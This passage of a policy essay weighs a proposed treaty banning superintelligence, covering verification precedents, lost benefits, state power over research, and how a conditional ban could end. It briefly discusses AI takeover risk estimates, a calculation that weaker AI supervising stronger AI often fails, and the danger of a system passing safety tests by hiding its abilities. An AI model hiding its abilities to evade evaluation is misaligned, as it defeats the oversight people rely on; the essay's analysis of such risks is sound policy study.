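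The same criterion would work badly for the models themselves. There are few innocent reasons to keep a tonne of anthrax, but a general-purpose AI model has thousands of peaceful uses, and its owner could cite any of them. The Chemical Weapons Convention combines the methods by using a general-purpose criterion to decide what is illegal, and lists of chemicals to decide what countries must declare and what inspectors should look at. A superintelligence treaty could use training thresholds in place of the lists.

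Chips resemble CFCs in how they can be inspected, because a few factories make them and inspectors can count them as they leave. A trained model is more like a germ, because its owner can copy it, hide it on a small device, or delete it before an inspection.

Supporters of a ban sometimes overstate how encouraging the precedents are. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an article on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites biological weapons treaties alongside nuclear and chemical ones as partial models for verifying compliance. But NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, says the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification. The world survived the Soviet violations of that convention, but it might not survive a single superintelligence built in secret. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders could one day have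 to weigh the risk that a covert project succeeds against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

### Lost benefits

In Shapira's debate, Ball described a future model that has solved the great open problems in mathematics, speeds up science, and writes code and reasons about law better than anyone. He expected such a system by about 2030, did not think it would threaten anyone, and feared that a ban would cover it. Levent Alpöge found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in November 2026. The proof is a step towards the system Ball described, and it supports his view that great mathematical ability is not dangerous by itself. However, supporters of a ban worry about the same model's growing role in AI research.

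Tegmark replied that most of the benefits don't require superintelligence, and that it would be better to build superintelligence safely in 20 years than to rush it in three. The treaty draft would have greater drawbacks than his reply suggests, because it also limits models far below superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would mean losing beneficial abilities and America's technological lead, and would impose costs on industry and financial markets.

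The disagreement depends on how much a ban would lower the risk of extinction, as a rough calculation shows. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose a safe superintelligence would prevent a tenth of those deaths, so that six million more people die for each year of delay. If a ban lowers the chance of extinction by one percentage point, it saves 80 million of today's eight billion people on average, which would justify about 13 years of delay. Ball puts the chance that AI takes over and kills large numbers of people at around 0.01%. Removing all of that risk would save at most 800,000 lives on average, which would justify about seven weeks of delay.

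Narayanan and Kapoor would object to both answers. Like Müller and Spielkamp, they distrust numerical estimates of AI risk, which often differ by orders of magnitude. They also argue that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a serious objection to a ban based on one person's estimate, but a weaker reason to let companies proceed, because their decision also depends on a controversial belief about the risk and everyone else bears the consequences.

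### Government power over research and computing

Ball's worst fear is tyranny, rather than losing an AI race to China. If only an approved group may work on superintelligence, that group has a monopoly on what could be the most powerful technology ever made. Kapoor and Narayanan worry about a gradual expansion of state power. They ask supporters of strong restrictions to say in advance where they would stop, and whether they would accept limits on open models or on researchers moving between countries.

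They cite encryption as a warning. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed that it always have a way to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released encryption software. It later dropped most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

*Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?*, another article on the book's website, replies that governments already ban dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons without becoming totalitarian. The book's authors want a treaty that stops governments, too, from building superintelligence. They argue that controls need not be very invasive if they start now, while leading AI still requires huge numbers of specialised chips. They warn that in ten years a consumer laptop might be enough.

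The reply is persuasive about large data centres, which few people own, but less so about research. The draft treaty would stop people from publishing or teaching some ideas about AI, and a government could misuse that power more easily than the power to count chips. The draft partly answers Kapoor and Narayanan's question about limits, because it leaves small clusters unmonitored and its drafters oppose monitoring home computers. But if the restrictions on research failed, governments would come under pressure to monitor smaller systems too.

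### How would a ban end?

Ball objects to the 2025 Statement's condition for lifting the prohibition, proof of safety, even more than to the prohibition itself. In a comment quoted by Mowshowitz, Ball said he would have "remained silent" if the Statement had said that nobody should ever build superintelligence. He argued in the debate that nobody can establish whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it and testing them in a controlled setting. Someone would need permission to do that, which would again create the monopoly.

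Tegmark argues that companies in other industries have to show safety before they build. By Tegmark's account, a company that wants to build a nuclear reactor must first calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years. Ball replied that aircraft regulators check whether a plane's parts meet technical standards, which engineers developed through long experience, and don't ask for proof that the plane will never crash. Nobody has comparable standards for the parts of a superintelligence.

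Researchers can still learn something about controlling a superintelligence without building one. Tegmark and three students calculated how often a popular plan, in which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones, would fail. In their most optimistic scenario, it failed 92% of the time. A calculation like this can be a good reason to reject a plan, but a calculation showing that a plan will work is much harder to trust, because a superintelligence may behave in ways that weaker systems do not.

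Scher and colleagues share that concern. They expect the hardest control problems to appear only in very advanced systems, when it may be too late to recover from a failure. This supports both their case for banning superintelligence and Ball's doubt that the ban could ever end properly.

The treaty's drafters suggest several possible conditions for lifting the restrictions. Researchers would need a years-long record of solving problems in keeping AI under human control, and agreement that their methods would work on superintelligence. Governments would need strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous models. The last condition is a single AI project under global monitoring. That condition largely confirms Ball's prediction that a conditional ban would end with an officially approved builder, although monitoring by rival governments might make the project harder for any one of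 them to abuse.

A permanent ban avoids this problem because nobody has to certify anything. The conventions on biological weapons and blinding lasers have no end date, and few people regret that because hardly anyone hopes for a safe biological weapon, but many people hope for a safe superintelligence. A permanent ban would also remove the very strong commercial reason to pay for research on controlling superintelligence that a company would have if it could sell the system after proving it safe.

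The Statement's other condition, strong public support, could keep a ban in place for reasons unrelated to safety. Ball said in the debate that he would not be very concerned about a Supreme Court vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world. A panel that could also consider jobs might block a model that was safe but replaced many workers. A democracy might legitimately choose to do that, but drafters should decide in advance whether the ban should cover such models.

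A conditional ban can also be lifted too easily. In 2014 the US government paused funding for some experiments that could make viruses more dangerous. It ended the pause in 2017 after adopting a procedure for reviewing such experiments, although no one had shown that they were safe. In 2025 it paused funding again.

A treaty could instead raise its limits in steps. Inspectors might allow training runs ten times larger, test whether the control methods worked as researchers had predicted, and stop raising the limits if they did not. This would produce some of the experience that Ball says standards need. The approach would still be dangerous if a step produced the first system able to pass the tests by hiding its abilities.
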